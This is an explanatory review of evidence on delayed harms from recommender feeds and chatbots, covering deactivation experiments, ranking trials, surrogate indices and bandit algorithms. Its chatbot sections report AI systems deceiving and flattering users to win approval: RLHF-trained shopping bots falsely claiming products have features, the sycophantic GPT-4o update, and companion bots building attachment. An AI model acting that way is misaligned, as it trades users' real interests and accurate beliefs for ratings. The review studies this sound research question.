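Ad blindness and lost listeners eventually cost a company money, so it has a reason to look for them and can find them in its own data if it measures for long enough. Harm to users' mood, sleep or friendships may never appear in that data, because it need not reduce how much they use the product.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, looked for such harm by paying people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the US elections of November 2018. They asked 2,743 users how much they would need to be paid, then randomly divided the 61% who named less than $102 into two groups. One group received $102 to deactivate their accounts, and the other carried on as usual. More than 90% of the paid group complied.

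Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. Their overall wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly 25–40% of the average effect of psychological treatments such as therapy. An index of political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but knowledge of the news also fell, by 0.19 standard deviations.

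The same people valued Facebook highly. After adjusting the sample to resemble US users, the researchers found that the median price for giving it up for four weeks was $100. Time away reduced the price people asked to stay off for another four weeks by up to 14%. Several weeks after the experiment, they were using the mobile app about 22% less than the control group. So before the experiment, at least some of them had probably overestimated Facebook's value to them.

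The wellbeing result comes mainly from surveys of people who knew they had left Facebook. Answers to short daily text messages also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. The experiment tested the whole service, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the ranking of posts. It also can't show whether harm builds up over years of use, because participants were away for only four weeks.

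### Experiments with different rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested alternative feed rankings without needing the platforms' permission. They recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, some people saw the normal feeds and others saw one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked posts that showed compassion or curiosity higher and posts with insults or moral outrage lower.

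Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points, which is roughly how much it widens in the United States over two and a half years, on average. The alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce usage.

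The polarization result is modest evidence. It was one of ten main outcomes, it barely reached statistical significance, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their browsing, so a platform making the same change might see a larger effect.

These studies show little sign that the effect grows with time. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed what people saw on X for only ten days and found a shift of 2.1 points, although they used a different ranking method. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) moved X users between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one and found no change in hostility between parties. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram also found no effect on polarization.

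It is hard to change users' wellbeing by changing the ranking, or at least hard to measure the change. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a company needs about 6,300 survey answers from each group, and for a difference of 0.01 it needs about 157,000. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of its new ranking with a group kept on the old one for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing.

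These results make it unlikely that any one of these changes has a large average effect. The experiments could still miss serious harm to a few people. For example, diet videos that most users enjoy may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The experiments could also miss harm that reaches everyone. If publishers write angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, people in both groups will read those posts, and comparing the groups won't reveal the harm.

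### Evidence from inside Meta

Court cases have made public some of what Meta knew about how people used its protective settings. According to a 2021 document quoted in a Massachusetts case, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the option on themselves, while 35% left it on when it was the default.

In August 2026 a former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland, California, that the company had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its effect on core metrics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). If the testimony is accurate, Meta already knew of a possible protection and chose not to make it the default. Slower updates would not have changed that decision unless someone at the company could put wellbeing ahead of usage.

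On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement ended the trial before its jury decided whether the platforms had caused the harm.

In an earlier case, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Even if the verdict stands, it concerns the company's conduct, and a regulator cannot use it to determine how many users the design harmed or how long the harm took.

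### Suspected harms that did not appear

Long experiments can also give a company reason to worry less. Since 2013 Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads, assigning them when they open their accounts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared 53,083 users with and without ads and found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook.

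The researchers measured value by offering people between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, with a small chance that the offer would be carried out. In the earlier working paper by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), which used a nearly identical sample, the median value was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from $3.06 lower with ads to $1.25 higher. The difference was not significant even among people who had been on Facebook longest, which counts against the idea that people slowly come to dislike the ads.

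This is strong evidence that ordinary Facebook ads do not greatly reduce what the typical active user thinks the service is worth. It is weaker evidence about people who left, because the survey covered only those who had used Facebook in the previous month. That omission could matter, since about 40% of Pandora's lost listening came from people who had stopped altogether. The study also didn't measure wellbeing, and several of the researchers worked for Meta. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook but valued it about the same, which is a reason not to judge value by time spent.

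*What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Kinni, 2024) describes a two-month experiment in 2017 on nearly three million people who used a search engine. For half of them, the search engine moved 17% of the ads in prominent positions to the side of the page. These people gradually came to use it less than the other half, especially if they had used it rarely or also used other search engines.

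Navdeep Sahni, who ran the study with Charles Zhang, concluded that people liked the search engine better with the ads. The study measured usage and did not ask people how satisfied they were. That conclusion assumes that people use a service more when they like it more, which the Facebook deactivation experiment gives some reason to doubt. Still, a plausible explanation for the result is that the ads led people to useful new websites that had not yet ranked high in the ordinary results. The search engine also reserved its prominent positions for ads above a quality threshold, which fits Google's finding that good ads make people more willing to look at the next one.

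## Chatbots trained on approval: ratings now and wellbeing later

Recommender systems learn mostly from what people do, such as clicking on a post or coming back the next day. A chatbot developer that uses RLHF also asks people what they think of an answer, usually before they have acted on it.

### A rating is partly a forecast

Suppose someone asks a shopping chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, buys the one it recommends and rates the conversation before the television arrives. The rating depends on what the buyer expects, and most of what the buyer knows about the television came from the chatbot. Training on such ratings can therefore teach a chatbot to raise expectations instead of helping people make better purchases. The problem is much smaller when people can check an answer immediately, for example by running code.

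Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe two ways of valuing a conversation. Let s be the true state of the world, including facts the user can't see, and let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect from what they do next, added up over time, with later benefits counting for less. In simplified form:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

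hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to s after talking to the chatbot, and P(s) is the probability from a separate model of the world that is not given the conversation. The chatbot's answer can change b but not P.

In the television example, suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. The television does not have 8K. If the chatbot admits this, the user buys nothing, and both the foresight and hindsight values are 0. If it lies and leaves the user 90% convinced, the user buys the television, and the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so RLHF would reward the lie. A world model with the correct specification would value the purchase at −1, and one that assigns 8K a 50% probability would value it at 0, so lying scores no better than honesty in either case. A world model that wrongly assigned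 8K a high probability would still reward the sale, but the chatbot could not raise that probability by misleading the user.

### Testing hindsight on shoppers

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop in which each customer had a requirement and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see every product's price and features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and judged which of two conversations was better. For RLHF, it made this judgment right after the decision. For the alternative, called hindsight simulation, it was first given some information about how the purchase had turned out. Each method used 10,000 of these comparisons to train small open models.

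The researchers scored true utility as 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that failed the requirement. A product that met the requirement scored the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. As RLHF training went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied while their true utility fell below zero. In one example where no product had 8K resolution, the RLHF chatbot claimed that two did, while the hindsight-trained chatbot said that none did. RLHF also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility when the chatbots recommended restaurants and university courses.

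The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, about 100 each. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Training method | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
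|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The difference between the two chatbots' first ratings could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. A company A/B testing on those ratings would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good, although one led people into purchases they mostly regretted. Among people who used the RLHF chatbot, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility.

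This is good evidence that ratings can mislead when people give them before they know the outcome. It is much weaker evidence about slow harm, because participants learned the outcome minutes after their first rating. The researchers could also look up that outcome, whereas nobody can look up whether a user will be glad in two years that they took a chatbot's advice to leave a job. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage situations will need other forms of simulation. For now, hindsight simulation can replace waiting only where developers already know roughly how an action leads to a result.

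### Days: the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 affected ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

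Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have shown whether the testers were right. It went ahead because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". A longer A/B test might not have changed the decision if OpenAI had still measured only whether people liked the model. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

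Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem before the full rollback. OpenAI's account does not show how the flattery affected the people who received it, or how a milder version would have affected them over a year.

### What users reward with a thumbs-up

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what a developer would reward if it trained a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks. The researchers used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for three risks: that a user might come to believe something false, hand a moral judgement to the chatbot, or let it make a personal decision for them. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation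 in a thousand.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when a conversation showed signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it. In about 50 cases, for example, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to partners or relatives, and many later said the words had not felt like their own.

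This fits the forecasting problem, since approval dropped once people had seen a result. But conversations in which users apparently adopted false beliefs still got more approval than average. Most of these users kept their false beliefs, and some ended relationships or lost money. If a developer had asked them to rate the conversation again a month later, many might still have rated it highly, so later ratings can correct a forecast only if people find out it was wrong.

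Users chose which conversations to rate, and the researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. They also tested a preference model (a kind of reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts designed to elicit these problems, it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. So the bias may remain in a reward model even when developers tried to train it for more than approval.

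### Weeks: attachment and loneliness

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript how a chatbot affects someone's friendships, so they have to follow people over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and tried to build a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned each participant to one.

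In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. A developer that compared the versions after one conversation would have correctly identified the more engaging ones but overestimated their later lead almost threefold. Meanwhile, people grew more attached. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and increased over the month. People who had used those versions also reported a stronger wish for future AI companionship.

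Neither emotional nor social health differed measurably between the two kinds of chatbot. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval extended only 0.05 standard deviations either side of zero, which is strong evidence against a large average effect within a month. A minority may have fared worse. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and the researchers estimated that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This pattern is a statistical category and not a diagnosis of addiction.

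*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 Americans discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and rated the conversations as more helpful than people with the other chatbots did. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. They spent just as much time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. Still, the ratings favoured the sycophantic chatbot throughout, and a developer would have missed this possible harm without asking about life outside the conversation.

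In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, a test similar to the earlier Facebook study. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so expectations may explain part of the result.

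About 84% of these users said they mostly used AI for productivity, and some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. If that explains the result, flattery was not the main problem. A more honest and useful assistant could replace at least as many conversations with colleagues and friends.

A chatbot's effects can also change while the chatbot stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot used personal information from a survey or earlier conversations. How useful and competent people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because of repeated use and less because of personalization. A developer that releases an update during such a period could easily mistake the effect of repeated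 use for an effect of the update.

These trials are short enough to fit between releases. A company that releases a new version every six weeks could run a four-week trial of one version before shipping the next, but it would have to start the trial almost immediately and would still miss any effect that took longer to appear.

### Why heavy use is hard to interpret

The largest warning signs often come from the heaviest chatbot users, and researchers rarely control how much people use chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

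People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. The researchers did not assign how long each person used the chatbot, so heavy use may have harmed people, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more often.

The average participant became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialized slightly less. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out the season or the holidays as the cause. Voice users initially seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users with the same amount of use. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for usage can distort the comparison when the treatment itself changes usage. The trial gives developers reasons to watch heavy users closely,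 but it can't establish how many minutes of use are safe.

### Trials that found benefits or no effect

Several studies found that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), chatbot conversations improved people's momentary wellbeing more than journaling for the same length of time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on AI companions, describes an experiment in which a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which college students who had a wellness chatbot ended with better emotional and general wellbeing than those who didn't.

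The benefit may depend on what else people could have been doing. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial with nearly 300 first-year students, led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. Students who texted another student became less lonely, but those who talked to a supportive AI companion did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The review, which appears to discuss the same trial, notes that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

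Advice can help too. Some participants in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) said that a chatbot's suggestions had helped them deal with problems in their relationships. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people said they had followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But *Position* notes that their wellbeing did not improve.

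The evidence for immediate relief is better than the evidence for lasting benefit or harm. Most effects measured over several weeks are small, and they vary with the chatbot, the user and the alternative it is compared with. These findings don't justify treating every companion or advice app as dangerous, but a developer can't take the relief people feel after a conversation as proof that they will do well over the next month.

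### A year or longer: wellbeing and skill

Evidence spanning a year is scarce and harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with people.

Only 439 users, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for dropouts, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left. They also did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people may have turned to the app because their lives were getting worse, rather than the app making their lives worse. On a six-week release cycle, the chatbot would also have changed about eight times between the two surveys.

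Ratings may similarly miss a loss of skill, because people judge help by whether it gets the work done. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can give learners a false sense of competence while weakening their understanding. Experts who lose skill, as the cancer specialists did, may become worse at judging the AI's answers, since checking them takes the same expertise. The ratings a developer collects would then become less reliable as users came to depend on the system more.

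Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters more when people need the skill to notice errors or to make decisions that reflect their own values. The system's design also matters. According to Denton and colleagues, older tutoring software improved learning, and early evidence suggests that generative AI can too if it gives students suitable support instead of doing the task for them.

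### The alignment myopia argument

Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training that focuses on immediate preferences and neglects later consequences. Developers who rely on ratings assume that what users prefer now is a good guide to what will benefit them over time. A chatbot may do no harm by drafting one difficult message to a friend, but if it drafts every such message for two years, the user may lose the ability to handle conflict. Ratings of individual drafts would not reflect that loss, so training on them would still favour the convenient draft.

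The argument covers thinking, relationships, emotions and a person's sense of identity and control. In each area, Denton and colleagues pair an immediate benefit with a possible later harm. Some of the harms would affect society as a whole, for instance if millions of people who use similar assistants come to express similar ideas. A developer could use this list to decide which late harms to look for, but not how fast to optimize, because Denton and colleagues do not estimate how long each harm takes or how many people it affects, and the evidence behind many of the entries is still thin.

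It is also uncertain how much of the problem comes from training on ratings, which Denton and colleagues accept is only one cause among several. Developers now also train models on written principles and artificial examples, though Denton and colleagues reply that principle-based methods still mostly assess single answers. Some early ratings also reflect more than short-term appeal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots as equally helpful, and these ratings stayed stable over the month even as ratings of engagement changed. But asking about helpfulness does not reliably solve the problem, because people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

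Waiting longer does not help if the measure is wrong. Denton and colleagues point out that recommender companies moved from clicks to "long-term value" but often defined it as whether users stayed. A chatbot company that trained on twelve-month retention could reward attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew without any gain in wellbeing.

*Position* proposes that developers keep training on immediate preferences for tasks such as coding and summarizing, where people can judge success at once. For personal advice, each company would offer at least one optional mode that it optimizes and tests for long-term wellbeing, partly by asking users about later results. Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. If someone kept asking for reassurance about a romantic interest, the coach could point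 out the repetition instead of offering comfort each time.

### The paternalism objection

A company that trains a chatbot to resist what users want has to decide what is good for them. People disagree about this, and a chatbot that lectures adults about their choices could be unwelcome and wrong. *Position* answers that users would choose the mode and could always overrule the chatbot, which would explain its disagreement in terms of their own goals. It concedes that default settings and labels would still steer people. Because the mode is optional, the people who most enjoy flattery may also be the least likely to choose it.

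The objection has less force when the later standard is the user's own. Hindsight simulation holds a chatbot to the shopper's stated requirement, and few people would object to getting the television they asked for. The objection applies more strongly to a company that trains a chatbot to lower users' scores on a loneliness questionnaire, because some users may knowingly prefer an evening with a chatbot to one with friends.

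But later preferences aren't always a neutral standard. People who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month wanted more AI companionship, and people who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement mostly kept them. Sharma and colleagues also say the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which would show up again in a later survey.

People's present choices can also be poorly informed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose after short conversations, without knowing how three weeks with such a chatbot might affect their satisfaction with friends. A company could tell users about the three-week result and let them choose again, which would respect their preferences more than hiding the result or choosing for them.

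## Getting evidence of late harm sooner

Before slowing its updates to match a late signal, a developer should find out how much of the delay it can remove. In the advice app example, the harm took eighteen months to show, and tracing and fixing it took another seven and a half months. Random assignment and good records could cut much of the time spent tracing and fixing. The first eighteen months are harder to shorten, because part of that time is how long the harm takes to develop.

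A *surrogate* is an early measurement used to predict a late outcome. Cholesterol was the surrogate for heart disease in the trial of trans fats. A good surrogate shortens the wait for onset because it changes before the harm appears. It also shortens accumulation when the late outcome is rare, since researchers can measure cholesterol in everyone but must wait for a few people to have heart attacks. If a surrogate predicts the late outcome poorly, it can make a harmful product look safe.

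### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats. These beats can turn into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. Doctors could count the beats with a portable monitor and see within days whether a drug reduced them. The FDA approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a dangerous fast rhythm, and doctors also gave similar drugs to people with milder disturbances. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data had already linked flecainide to new rhythm problems, particularly in people with heart disease.

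The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first gave each patient a drug and kept only the patients whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. So everyone in the comparison had already responded well by the early measure.

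The researchers stopped both drugs in 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die from a rhythm disturbance. The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped in 1992 because it also increased deaths. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. The drugs slow electrical signals, and in such hearts this can start a fatal rhythm even while the ordinary extra beats disappear.

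An earlier warning came from a six-week trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in 1980, in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how the researchers nevertheless concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia. Among the patients they could still examine at week six, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo, but this comparison left out the patients who had died. The researchers put the deaths down to chance and did not publish the trial until 1993.

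### What a valid surrogate requires

People with more extra beats after a heart attack really were more likely to die, so the surrogate did predict the outcome. But prediction is not enough. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989:

P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

Here Y is the late outcome, S the surrogate, X the person's background and W the treatment. Once a researcher knows S and X, learning W should not change the prediction of Y. In causal terms, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the surrogate. The heart drugs failed this test, because two similar patients with the same number of extra beats had different chances of dying if only one was taking the drug.

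A hidden common cause can also make a surrogate invalid. People with more free time may use an app more both this week and next year. A flood of notifications can raise this week's use without giving anyone more free time, so a forecast of next year's use based on this week's will be too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that such a change could raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention, a result statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

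### The surrogate index

Several surrogates together can cover more of the routes to a late outcome than one can. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them as follows:

1. Choose the late outcome Y, a set of early measurements S and background facts X.
2. Find older records that contain all three, and fit a model that predicts Y from S and X. These records need not include anyone who received the new treatment.
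3. Run a short randomized experiment on the new treatment and record S and X.
4. Use the model to predict Y for each participant. This prediction is the surrogate index.
5. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's average. The difference is the estimated late effect.

If the model is linear, the last two steps are to multiply the treatment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight in the model and add the results. Suppose older records show that each hour less per week spent with friends at week six predicts a loneliness score 0.4 points higher at eighteen months, and each extra point of dependence on a chatbot predicts a score 0.2 points higher. If a new version reduces users' time with friends by half an hour a week and raises their dependence by one point, the company can estimate the late effect on loneliness after six weeks instead of 78, as 0.4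 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 points.

The method requires random assignment (or an adequate substitute), surrogates that pass Prentice's test, and comparability, meaning that the same early measurements predict the same late outcome in the old records as in the new experiment. The data used in the five steps are not enough to test these assumptions together, so researchers can check them only where someone has waited for the late outcome.

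Athey and colleagues used early results to predict the long-term effect of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. They set the late results aside and predicted them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, using a model fitted to records from three other places. The programme had raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. With eighteen months of data, their estimate was 6.1 points, while assuming that the average effect over those eighteen months would last would have given 11.7. With only three months of data, their estimate was 1.1, so they still needed to wait longer than three months for a useful prediction.

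The close match is encouraging, but the comparability assumption failed its test. Later employment was about one percentage point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate also depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the eighteen-month data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

In nine long-running trials in development economics, surrogate indices underestimated positive late effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because some surrogates were missing. If harms are underestimated in the same way, a company could easily overlook a small one.

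### Tests at technology companies

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared decisions based on early predictions from a surrogate index with the results of Netflix experiments at 63 days. The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about four in five of the changes had no significant effect at 63 days. Of the changes that the early prediction showed as significantly beneficial, 79% were significantly beneficial at 63 days. The early prediction identified 65% of all the changes that proved beneficial, and it never favoured one that proved significantly harmful.

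They calculated that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more experiments, and that two-week tests would allow up to four times as many. This works well for a company looking for improvements, but it is less reassuring about late harm, because the early and late measures were the same daily metric.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covers a longer delay. The Boston Globe wanted to know which subscribers to offer discounts so that they would stay. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over eighteen months. Choosing discounts by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing policy.

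Results are worse when the model learns from ordinary usage records, because heavy users of a service differ from light users. At Pandora, several methods of this kind gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of ads, some with the wrong sign. The experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, though few platforms have run enough long ones. They also warned that an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading in a test of ranking. A company still has to run some long experiments to know whether it can trust its short ones.

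### Acting on partial evidence

A *bandit algorithm* chooses repeatedly among options and shifts toward those that turn out better. If each result takes 60 days, an ordinary bandit algorithm learns nothing for the first 60 days. Spotify had this problem with new podcasts, because it wanted to recommend shows that people would keep listening to for two months.

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, solved it by updating the forecast each day as listening data came in. As a simplified example, suppose half of new shows are habit-forming. Over two months, each new listener listens to a habit-forming show on 20 days and to any other show on 5. In the first week, 60% of listeners return often to a habit-forming show and 20% to one of the others. The algorithm recommends shows A and B to one person each, and only A's listener returns often.

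By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is habit-forming rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. For B it falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%. Expected listening rises from 12.5 days to 16.25 for A and falls from 12.5 to 10 for B. To choose the next recommendation, the algorithm randomly draws a type for each show using these probabilities and recommends the show with the better draw, choosing at random if they tie. It therefore picks A about 71% of the time, but still recommends B sometimes because one listener is weak evidence.

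In simulations using records of real listeners, this approach did almost as well as an imaginary algorithm that saw all 60 days at once. An algorithm that learned only from whether people returned on the second day did badly throughout. But when the researchers removed what this approach had learned from older shows, it did about as badly as an algorithm that waited 60 days.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test. For recently released shows, each recommendation led to over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days than one from the system that waited for complete results. The live version did not deliberately try uncertain shows, so the test is better evidence for the daily forecasts than for the bandit's experimentation.

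The approach depends on a stable link between early and late results. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, proved this for a choice among K options over T rounds, with a delay of d rounds and m possible early observations. They measured regret, the loss compared with using the best option throughout. If each early observation has a fixed average late result, the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee grows as √((K + min(m, d))T), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the link can change arbitrarily, the lowest guaranteed regret grows as √((K + d)T), the same as with no early observations. With four options, three possible observations and a delay of 78 weekly rounds, a stable link divides the bound by about 3.4.

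A bandit algorithm would mainly speed up the response to late harm. It could move users away from a suspect version while evidence was still coming in, provided its measurements included an early sign of the harm.

### Selling a drug on a surrogate

US accelerated approval leaves that response to a regulator. Since 1992 the FDA has let companies sell some drugs for serious conditions based on their effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. The surrogate gives earlier evidence of benefit but does little to reveal late harm, and more people take the drug while the evidence is incomplete.

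Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer treatments from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, ten (22%) were off the market for that use, and seven (15%) were still awaiting a decision. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 cases (43%), partly because the FDA often accepted another surrogate, such as the time until the cancer grew. But the typical time to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6.

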